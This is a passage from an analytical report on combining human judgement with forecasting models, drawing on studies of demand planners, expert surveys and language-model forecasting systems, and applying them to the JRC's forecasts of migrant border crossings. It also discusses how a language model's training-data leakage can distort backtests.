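| Retailer, mean error | 32.1% | 64.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Lowering a forecast improved its accuracy by every measure. Raising a forecast made it much less accurate at the retailer. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the mean error, probably because a few of the raised forecasts were far too high.

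Percentage errors exaggerate the difference somewhat. A forecast of 150 when sales are 50 has an error of 200%, while a forecast of 50 when sales are 150 has an error of 67%, although both miss by 100 units. But a similar difference appears in the share of adjustments that went in the wrong direction. At the manufacturers, this was 34% of upward adjustments and 28% of downward ones. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%.

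Bad timing doesn't explain most of these mistakes. If planners had correctly expected a rise but placed it a month too early, their next adjustment should usually have been right. At the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments that followed a wrong one were also wrong, about the same share as for adjustments overall.

The retailer's lowered forecasts also show how much the benefit of human judgement depends on the base forecast. The planners reduced the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have reduced it to 14.7%. The planners had improved on a poor model, and analysts might do the same with the JRC network.

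### Small changes and optimism

Planners tend to make smaller adjustments when they are unsure, so the 2006 paper treats the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable they thought their information was. The next table shows how often they adjusted in the right direction. "Small" and "large" mean below and above the median size for that direction in each organisation.

| | Small adjustments | Large adjustments |
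|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast slightly, they improved its accuracy only slightly more than half the time, and the retailer's planners did so less than half the time. Planners may have made many of these small changes in response to random variation. In the working paper's experiment, people kept adjusting forecasts even though the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

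Small changes to forecasts also take time. According to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners, a pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. A food manufacturer adjusted 91% of the forecasts from its expensive software.

Planners' adjustments also tended to be optimistic. After planners had raised a forecast, it was too high 66% of the time at the manufacturers and 83% of the time at the retailer. Wishful thinking or incentives could explain this. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a survey in which 64% of forecasters considered a forecast that was too low more costly than one that was too high. In earlier experiments, people raised their forecasts when they knew the company wanted to avoid running out of stock, even though the researchers had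 told them to predict the most likely demand. The paper's own experiment had 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. High stock targets led to more overforecasting during sales promotions.

This bias could go either way in forecasts of border arrivals. Officials may hope for fewer arrivals and forecast too few, or fear being caught unprepared and forecast too many. Member states have reasons to favour both high and low forecasts. A migration team therefore can't assume that lowering a forecast is safer than raising it, as the companies found, and would have to measure its own analysts' bias.

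### Later field studies

Later studies of demand forecasts are generally less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Lowering a forecast typically helped, particularly when the change was large, while raising one was more likely to make it worse. Results also varied between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, say that accuracy improvements ranged from 16.5% to 84.4%, apparently meaning the share of products that improved.

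Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts the software lacked. The planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues instead. However, a procedure that removed their typical bias did improve the adjusted forecasts, so the adjustments may contain useful information despite being badly calibrated.

Planners have less to correct when the software forecasts better. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines how planners changed a machine-learning system's forecasts. The study covered 30 million forecasts for a large European grocery chain, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the three researchers work. On average, the planners did not make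 the forecasts more accurate, and optimism was again part of the reason.

Planners adapt to better software to some extent. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to an AI-based system. People made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. But they reacted more strongly to errors when they thought the forecasts came from AI, even if the system performed no worse than a traditional model. A team that changes its model may therefore also change how its experts respond to the forecasts.

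Some field results are more encouraging. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain, but made them worse when stakeholders put pressure on them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* probably describes the same research, which took place at a car-parts retailer deciding which products to stock.

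In all these comparisons, planners chose which forecasts to change, so the changed ones may have been unusual from the start. In an experiment, researchers can avoid that problem by deciding in advance which forecasts people may change. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment in retail to compare full automation with two kinds of collaboration. They expected the best arrangement to depend on how uncertain the forecast was and how far ahead it was made.

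Accuracy may not be the best measure of whether judgement helped. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran an experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops where software set stock levels from forecasts. The data covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants (web appendix). Letting merchants override the forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The results also confirmed that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to higher profits.

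Similarly, if missing a surge in border crossings is much worse than preparing for one that never comes, analysts could be worth consulting even if their false alarms made the average forecast slightly less accurate. But it would be better to publish an honest forecast and allow for this difference when deciding how much capacity to prepare. If analysts build a safety margin into their classes, nobody can tell how many people they actually expect.

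### Weighing private information against an algorithm

Even people who have important information tend to use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

The first invented border shows how this reduces accuracy. Suppose the algorithm always forecasts 100 crossings. In one month out of four, the analyst knows of something that will add 150 crossings. The analyst's own forecasts have a random error of 60, and nothing else affects the count.

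| How the analyst combines the forecasts | Typical error, ordinary months | Typical error, months with news | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives both equal weight | 30 | 81 | 48 |
| Always uses the best constant weight, 61% on own forecast | 37 | 69 | 47 |
| Uses the algorithm in ordinary months and own forecast when there is news | 0 | 60 | 30 |

A constant weight on the analyst's judgement is too high in ordinary months, when the analyst only adds noise, and too low when there is news. Choosing the best constant weight therefore hardly helps.

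Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants could see an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. The results confirmed the bias towards a constant weight, which increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In a third, discouraging averaging and having people depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut errors by 34%. This approach is similar to the question that Ibrahim, Kim and Tong recommend.

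*A planner centric approach* (Van Hove, 2024) similarly suggests that companies give planners an automatic explanation of what is driving a forecast before the planners change it. Such explanations should be easy to produce for the JRC model, since its only inputs are the year, the month and the class.

However, the model gives every class the same weight, whether it reflects a confirmed treaty or a vague feeling. Shrinking all the classes by the same amount doesn't solve this. A simple remedy would be to let analysts answer "no view"; the team would then use the base forecast for that route and half-year. The table suggests that this could reduce errors considerably, provided the analysts can tell when they know something.

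They may find that difficult. In two experiments described in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters received the average effect of past promotions along with other facts and figures. The extra information distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the related problem of correlation neglect, in which people overlook how far their own information overlaps with an AI system's.

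### Numbers and priors as inputs to a model

The studies so far concern people who change a finished forecast. Far fewer test judgement as an input to the model.

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compared five ways of combining planners' judgement with an algorithm, using a laboratory experiment and a field study. Four were established: adjusting the finished forecast, statistically correcting the human forecast, averaging human and model forecasts, and using judgement as a model input. The fifth, "human-guided learning", was new. Its algorithm trains on human judgement and repeatedly updates a linear weighting of that judgement and the model's predictions.

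Human-guided learning was more accurate than all four established methods. It performed about as well as another recent method, integrative judgment learning, and sometimes better.

Of the five methods, using judgement as a model input is the closest to the JRC's, but it was not the best way to use planners' forecasts. The result is also a reason to collect real human judgements and let an algorithm learn how much to rely on them. The JRC model can't learn this because its classes are derived from outcomes.

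The main example for migration is Bijak and Wiśniowski's 2010 study, which found that expert knowledge substantially affected the forecasts of a Bayesian model. That does not mean it made them more accurate. When there is little data and the prior is strong, experts can change the forecast a lot, and they can move it away from the eventual figure as easily as towards it. The study is better evidence about how far ahead anyone can forecast migration than about the value of consulting experts.

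### Coarse answers as inputs

There is even less evidence on coarse judgement. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied a British retailer whose planners could change the model as well as its forecasts, for example by adding a variable for a special event. Such a variable works much like a class covariate with two values. The planner only says that an event will take place, and the model estimates its effect on sales from similar past events.

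The planners could identify important events, but did so inconsistently and added variables too often. As a result, changing the model helped less than Sroginis had expected. She still considers the approach promising, because it is mentally easier than adjusting a number and a planner can apply one change to many products at once. In one of her laboratory experiments, having people consider pieces of information separately improved their forecasts and led to fewer and smaller adjustments. A migration team could similarly ask analysts about a route's politics, smugglers and border controls one at a time before asking them to choose a class.

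Nolte and Pohlmeier provide the most direct test of forecasts from coarse answers. They converted the financial experts' answers in the Mannheim survey into six-month forecasts for 13 series. For the 39 months from March 2001 to May 2004, they compared these forecasts with those from a random walk, which forecasts no change, and from models that used only past values.

Carlson and Parkin's bell-curve method never beat the random walk, which forecasts no change, by a statistically significant margin. The random walk was significantly better for Japanese inflation and for the main German, British and French share indices. On the German index, the typical error was 1,297 points for the experts' answers and 1,006 for the random walk.

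The next table shows how often three kinds of forecast predicted the right direction, averaged over the series in each group. The forecasts in the last column come from a regression that combines the experts' answers with recent changes in the series.

| Series | Experts' answers | Past values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (3) | 44% | 80% | 77% |
| Short-term interest rates (3) | 50% | 61% | 68% |
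| Share indices (5) | 39% | 57% | 43% |
| Exchange rates (2) | 73% | 60% | 53% |

Past values predicted inflation so well that adding the experts' expectations did not improve the forecasts. The experts did better than past values only on exchange rates. They did not anticipate turning points, which is particularly discouraging because turning points are the main reason to consult an expert. Experts from banks, insurers and industrial firms did equally poorly.

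The regression that combines experts' answers with past changes is the closest of these methods to a class covariate. Its best results were for interest rates. For the German rate, its typical error was 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for the random walk, although the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Central banks largely determine short-term rates, and an expert may recognise a central bank's intentions before its decisions appear in the data. A border analyst trying to judge a government's intentions is in a similar position.

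The poor results for shares are less relevant to migration, because share prices already reflect much of what financial experts know, whereas no market builds analysts' knowledge into the Frontex counts. The test was also short, since its 39 overlapping six-month forecasts cover only about seven separate half-years. That period included a long fall in share prices, and a group that was too optimistic throughout it would look bad month after month for what was really one mistake.

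Outside finance, the food-security experts mentioned earlier predicted about two thirds of crises using coarse ratings. These ratings clearly contain information, but the success rate alone doesn't show how much they would add to a model that already included the latest ratings.

### Experts against machine learning

Two studies seem to disagree about whether professionals can forecast the economy better than a machine. *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, 2020) compared forecasts of inflation and economic growth from several US surveys with those of a machine-learning algorithm. The algorithm could use hundreds of pieces of information, but only those available before the survey's deadline, and its settings also had to be chosen without hindsight.

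The machine was more accurate across a range of surveys and respondent types. The gap was largest from 2013 to 2018, when the median professional forecaster's growth forecasts were 30% less accurate than the machine's and the inflation forecasts 42% less accurate. The professionals overestimated growth by about a third. All types of respondents often gave too much weight to their own beliefs and too little to public information. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found a similar problem in a fact-checking experiment, where people underused an AI system's predictions mostly because they were overconfident about their own information.

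However, Bianchi and colleagues describe the machine's advantage as incremental. The machine also failed to detect the Great Recession in real time, with errors about as large as the professionals'.

*The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (Ye, 2025), a preliminary draft, reaches a more favourable conclusion about experts. It compares financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings with machine-learning forecasts based on public data. The study covers 47 countries and more than 200 economic shocks, from global crises to national ones such as Argentina's 2001 default.

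At the start of a shock, analysts were significantly better than the algorithms at short-term forecasts. Ye attributes this to "soft information", meaning context and non-public knowledge missing from the public data. The advantage shrank as the shock continued and the analysts' forecasts became more biased and noisier. In the 2020 pandemic, for example, analysts did better at first, but the algorithms overtook them as the crisis continued and the analysts turned pessimistic. Soft information was more useful in developing economies, which have less public data, and less useful in long-term forecasts.

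### Why both findings can be true

These results fit together if the value of private information changes over time while people's errors never go away. Suppose the model uses public information perfectly. The analyst uses the same public information and also knows the effect of the private information, but adds a constant bias and some random error. Both face the same unpredictable variation. Their mean squared errors are

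model: variance of private information's effect + unpredictable variance

analyst: bias² + variance of random error + unpredictable variance

The analyst is more accurate when the variance of the private information's effect exceeds the squared bias plus the variance of the random error. Ye's study uses a fuller version of this decomposition, which De Silva and Thesmar developed.

The next table gives invented figures for monthly border crossings. The private information column shows the standard deviation of that information's effect, and the unpredictable variation has a standard deviation of 40.

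| Period | Private information | Bias | Random error | Model's typical error | Analyst's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 10 | 20 | 41 | 46 |
| Start of a shock | 50 | 10 | 20 | 64 | 46 |
| Later in the shock | 25 | 30 | 30 | 47 | 58 |

The model becomes worse at the start of the shock because its data is missing something important, while the analyst is no more skilled than in calm months.

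If 33 of 40 months are calm, three fall at the start of a shock and four fall later in it, the model's typical error over the whole period is 44 and the analyst's is 47. Two studies could therefore both be correct if one found the model better on average over all months and the other found the analyst's error 28% smaller at the start of a shock.

The example also explains how forecasters can have valuable information and still overweight it. Once the team has removed the bias, the best weight for the analyst's departure from the model is

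variance of private information's effect ÷ (variance of private information's effect + variance of random error)

The right weight for analysts' views is 20% in calm months and 86% at the start of a shock. Analysts who always give their own views full weight are therefore close to the right weight when a shock begins, but far above it the rest of the time. On average, they overweight their beliefs, as Bianchi and colleagues found.

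The Great Recession still seems to be an exception, since professional forecasters missed it along with the machine. This may be partly because they were forecasting the whole economy, about which most information is public, whereas Ye's analysts follow individual companies and may hear from managers directly. Timing may matter too, because Ye's evidence is about the period after a shock has started, when recognising it is much easier than predicting it would have been.

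### When judgement is likely to help

Border analysts meet some, but not all, of the conditions under which judgement has improved forecasts. They can probably help most where the data lag behind events. When a neighbouring government stops policing its coast, analysts can hear about it within days, months before the effect shows up in Frontex's counts. Public data on smuggling and on conditions in many countries of origin are also poor, and soft information filled similar gaps in the developing economies Ye studied.

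The financial analysts' advantage was in short-term forecasts, such as Ye's example of 30 days ahead. The JRC's analysts have to set classes for a whole year, and this longer horizon counts against them. Their class for the first half-year could be quite reliable even if their class for the second is little better than a guess. The JRC could allow for this by shrinking the second class more strongly towards the average, or by using a base forecast for the second half-year unless an analyst can name a specific reason for a change.

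Asking analysts for a specific reason would also help to separate changes based on new information from needless adjustments. The company studies suggest that an analyst should change the forecast because of an identifiable event that isn't reflected in the model's data, such as the coastguard losing half its budget. A feeling that the situation is less stable probably isn't specific enough. Political pressure is harder to deal with, but recording each analyst's class before discussing it with member states would at least show whether the discussion changed it.

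A scale with three classes rules out small adjustments, an advantage that studies of numerical forecasts can't test directly. On the first invented border, moving up one class adds 90 crossings to a forecast of 100, so an analyst can't adjust the forecast by 5% just to feel useful. The JRC loses some of this advantage by accepting values such as 0.2.

But the company planners' large adjustments probably did well because the planners made them only when they had good information. Analysts who have to choose a class for every route and half-year can't be so selective. If they are unsure whether July belongs in class 0 or class 0.5, they still have to make a large change or none, and a wrong guess harms the forecast as much as a mistake they were confident about.

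Asking analysts for a probability for each class would let them express that doubt. It might also make them more realistic about extreme outcomes. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter, cites promising research in which people became less overconfident when they had to assign probabilities to extreme outcomes. With the JRC's classes, an analyst who expects a quiet year would also have to say how likely a very busy one is.

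## Language models in the analyst's role

Many teams have no experienced analysts to consult, and those that do rarely keep a record of what the analysts expected. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might help with both problems. It can process data and news about thousands of series, and a forecaster can run it on past years to create the missing record. Several systems from 2026 use language models to adjust a finished forecast or to supply an input. But these systems are hard to test on past events because the language model's training data may include the outcomes.

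### How JudgeCast works

In *JudgeCast*, Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026) built a system in which the pretrained model Chronos-2 forecasts a series from its own past values and OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini adjusts the forecast. Neither model needs extra training.

Suppose the system has to forecast the price of electricity over four hours, using published forecasts of demand and wind power as covariates. The base forecast is €50 for the first two hours and €60 for the last two. The language model then works in two steps:

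1. For each covariate and hour, it chooses one of five labels (−−, −, 0, + or ++) for the covariate's expected effect on the price, relative to the base forecast. The wind forecast is unusually strong all day, so it gets a −. Expected demand is unusually high in the last two hours, so it gets a + there.
2. It groups the hours that have the same combination of labels and chooses one adjustment in euros for each group.

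At both steps, the model can also see up to five similar cases from a store of past decisions.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Label for demand | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Label for wind | − | − | − | − |
| Adjustment | −5 | −5 | +3 | +3 |
| Final forecast | 45 | 45 | 63 | 63 |
| Actual price | 40 | 42 | 54 | 52 |

The adjustment reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 66 to 59. The prices alone aren't enough to determine which label was wrong. Wind may have lowered prices more than expected, or high demand may not have raised them.

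The language model therefore proposes four other sets of labels based on the base forecast's errors, without seeing its original labels. It then chooses new adjustments for all five sets, this time without using past cases. The next table shows the original labels and two of the alternatives.

| Labels | Adjustments | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (base forecast) | 0 in every hour | 66 |
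| Original labels | −5, then +3 | 59 |
| Demand 0, wind − | −5 in every hour | 11 |
| Demand + in the last two hours, wind −− | −9, then −6 | 1.5 |

The system stores the best set, along with its adjustments and the reasons for them, only if it beats the base forecast. On the next windy day, the language model can look up this case and lower the price forecast further. Kwon and colleagues note that beating the base forecast doesn't prove that the labels describe the covariates' true effects.

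The stored labels partly resemble the JRC's outcome-derived classes, because the language model proposes the alternatives after seeing the errors. On the electricity-price datasets, this produced a decision that beat the base forecast in 85% to 94% of the training periods. These percentages do not indicate how often the model would succeed without knowing the outcome.

### What the labels and stored cases contribute

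Kwon and colleagues tested JudgeCast on hourly electricity prices in five markets, hourly electricity demand in Austria, and daily sales at ten Rossmann shops. JudgeCast had the lowest errors on all seven datasets. On average, its squared error was 16.7% lower than the strongest competitor's, and its absolute error was 6.5% lower.

However, the competitors did not include Chronos-2 with the same covariates. On five of the seven datasets, the strongest competitor was Chronos-2 without covariates, so some of JudgeCast's advantage may come from having more data. In a separate test on the Nordic and German price data, feeding the covariates directly to Chronos-2 worked better than JudgeCast. For German prices, its squared error was 73, compared with JudgeCast's 159.

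Comparing versions of JudgeCast gives better evidence of what the labels contribute. The next table shows how squared error changed when the language model had to choose labels before choosing an adjustment, and then when it could also use stored cases.

| Dataset | Adding labels | Adding stored cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic prices | −4.6% | −8.6% |
| US prices | −0.7% | −14.3% |
| Belgian prices | −0.8% | −1.4% |
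| French prices | −1.2% | −0.5% |
| German prices | −9.6% | −1.9% |
| Austrian demand | +7.4% | −28.8% |
| Rossmann sales | +1.9% | −29.2% |

The labels reduced squared error by 3.4% on average for the five price datasets, mostly because of the Nordic and German ones. Absolute error rose on the other three. The labels also raised squared error on the last two datasets, which have longer forecast periods of a week and 48 days. Kwon and colleagues explain that JudgeCast makes the same adjustment to all steps with the same labels, although those steps can need different adjustments over a long period. This is another drawback of a coarse scale. For Austrian demand, squared error was 16% higher with the labels than with the base forecast alone.

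Adding stored cases reduced squared error by 12.1% on average across the seven datasets, but by only 5.3% on the price data. Reconsidering the labels afterwards was essential to this improvement. When the system stored only original decisions that had beaten the base forecast, its squared error was higher on four of the seven datasets than with no stored cases.

This kind of learning needs many past forecasts. JudgeCast had 477 daily forecasts to learn from for each price market, but the JRC's analysts would take almost 48 years to set as many classes.

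### When a covariate is unreliable

An analyst may correctly foresee a busy period but get the timing wrong. Kwon and colleagues tested a similar problem by shifting one covariate by six or twelve hours. They shifted the demand forecast in the Nordic price data and the wind and solar forecast in the German price data. The table shows squared errors.

| | Accurate timing | Shifted 6 hours | Shifted 12 hours |
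|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic: Chronos-2 without covariates | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Nordic: Chronos-2 with covariates | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Nordic: JudgeCast | 19.7 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| German: Chronos-2 without covariates | 224 | 224 | 224 |
| German: Chronos-2 with covariates | 73 | 132 | 196 |
| German: JudgeCast | 159 | 175 | 186 |

Feeding the covariates directly to Chronos-2 worked best when they were accurate, but JudgeCast was better in both markets when they were shifted by twelve hours. The language model relied slightly less on the shifted covariate. In the Nordic data, it gave the demand forecast a 0 in 30% of hours at the largest shift, up from 24% with accurate timing.

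Feeding the covariates directly, though, gave a lower absolute error at every shift. Squared error gives more weight to large mistakes, so JudgeCast seems to avoid some of the worst errors but to be less accurate in ordinary hours. The better choice depends on how much worse a large error is than several small ones.

### Language models that read the news

JudgeCast's labels interpret data that the forecaster already has, such as the wind forecast. The JRC's analysts are supposed to add information from outside the data, so JudgeCast's results can't show how useful that information is. JudgeCast also changes a finished forecast, and its language model has to estimate how many euros a + is worth. The JRC's class is instead an input to the network, which learns from past counts how many crossings a class represents.

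Other systems give the language model text that the forecasting model can't use. *Nexus* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) combines a numerical forecast with two forecasts that a language model makes from dated reports of events. One starts from the overall shape of the coming period, and the other goes step by step. The system weights each forecast by its accuracy on earlier data. Its error was 26% lower than that of the best pretrained forecasting model for temperatures and 14% lower for electricity demand. The gains were much smaller for share and commodity prices.

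The correlation between the forecasts' errors helps explain the difference. Averaging two forecasts with equally large errors reduces the typical error by 16% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, but by only about 3% if the correlation is 0.9. On weather and electricity, the language model's errors had correlations of 0.31 to 0.51 with those of the pretrained forecasting models. On financial markets, the correlations between forecasters' errors were 0.78 to 0.88. A language model that reads about border crossings would be most useful if the correlation between its errors and the base model's were as low as on weather and electricity.

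Language models also have to learn when to leave a forecast unchanged. In *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to revise forecasts from TimesFM using text such as reports of events. On the main set of test series, only GPT-5 improved on the original forecasts, by less than 1%. They then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on examples of successful revisions. In 29% of test cases, none of five trial revisions had helped, so the training also included such cases, with the original forecast as the right answer. The trained model reduced squared error by 12.4% on series it had trained on and 11.2% on new ones. It left about a fifth of the forecasts unchanged.

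Liu and colleagues also found that outcomes can be poor training examples. When they trained the model to reproduce the recorded values directly, its squared error was 74% higher than TimesFM's. Examples of reasoning worked better when they were written without knowledge of the outcome, though the forecaster could still use the outcome to choose among them. These results are a reason to prefer judgements that someone could have made at the time, although they don't directly test outcome-derived classes.

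In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, a language model adjusted TimesFM's forecasts of ticket sales on a Chinese air route. The adjustments cut the mean absolute error over the 2026 Spring Festival holiday from 857 to 102, in arbitrary units. The model detected that the base forecast had missed the holiday and substituted the previous year's holiday sales, a simple rule that a forecaster could apply without a language model. The system does keep a useful record of the dates, reason, evidence and confidence for each change.

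*TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) describes CoCo, the system closest to the JRC's method because its judgements enter the model as inputs. A language model reads text and past values, then produces a forecast and a measure of its confidence for each future step. Chronos-2 takes both as covariates. The developers first train the language model to give Chronos-2 more useful covariates, then train Chronos-2 on the resulting covariates. Unlike the JRC network, Chronos-2 can therefore learn from judgements that are sometimes wrong, and it can use the confidence measure to determine when to rely on them less.

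### When the model already knows the outcome

Training a forecasting model on a language model's past judgements works only if the language model could have made them without information about what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose share price surged in July 2020 after news of a loan to make drug ingredients. If a language model was trained on later text, that text probably included both the announcement and reports of the surge. When given the headline and asked for a forecast, the model may simply recall what happened.

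A current language model given migration news from early 2015 might likewise assign class 1 to border crossings that autumn because its training data covers the crisis. Its judgement would look excellent in a test but reveal little about its ability to foresee the next crisis. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore urge caution about claims that language models forecast as well as people.

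Even a vague memory can make a forecast look much better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that remembered information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the squared error falls by

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

On the first invented border, a forecast of 100 crossings made without knowledge of the outcome would miss the actual 300 by 200. If slight memorization of the outcome moves the forecast halfway, to 200, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%. According to Zhang and Stadie, this benefit is largest for outcomes that surprised people and received a lot of coverage. Major regime shifts, the events that matter most here, fit that description, so tests on past data are least reliable for them.

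*Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) used a language model to score the importance of past headlines and told it to disregard how famous the events later became. The paper warns that this instruction can't remove what the model learned in training.

A common check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. But a model legitimately has more information about the period just before its cutoff, so its accuracy may decline over time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. They recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data could not have included the answers.

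A model can also have memorized outcomes without a measurable effect on its forecasts. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave language models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Six of seven modern models clearly did better than models trained only on earlier text. However, when the modern models used central-bank documents to help estimate current growth, memorization did not detectably improve their estimates. The test could not detect error reductions smaller than about 9% to 13%, so a smaller effect remains possible.

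JudgeCast's test data date from 2015 to 2019, long before the release of GPT-5 mini, and Kwon and colleagues report no check for leakage. A model is unlikely to have memorized thousands of hourly prices, but it might have learned about unusual periods in training. The comparisons of forecasts with and without labels are less vulnerable to leakage than those with other forecasting methods, because the same language model made both sets of forecasts.

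The simplest precaution is to test only on events after the language model's training cutoff. Das and colleagues ran their main test on data from after September 2025 and left out newer language models whose training overlapped with it. For border crossings, the same precaution would leave little more than one year of monthly counts, too few for a serious test of twelve-month forecasts.

Another option is a model trained only on text written before the news it assesses. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents such models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. The version with training data ending in December 2014 could assess migration news from 2015 without having been trained on accounts of the crisis. These models are small, though, and may be much worse than current ones at interpreting the news.

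The JRC team could also ask a current language model for classes whenever it asks its analysts, and record both sets of answers before the forecast period begins. That record would grow slowly, but the model could make similar forecasts for many other series, such as asylum applications by nationality, at little extra cost. The team could then learn sooner whether the model's judgements are reliable.
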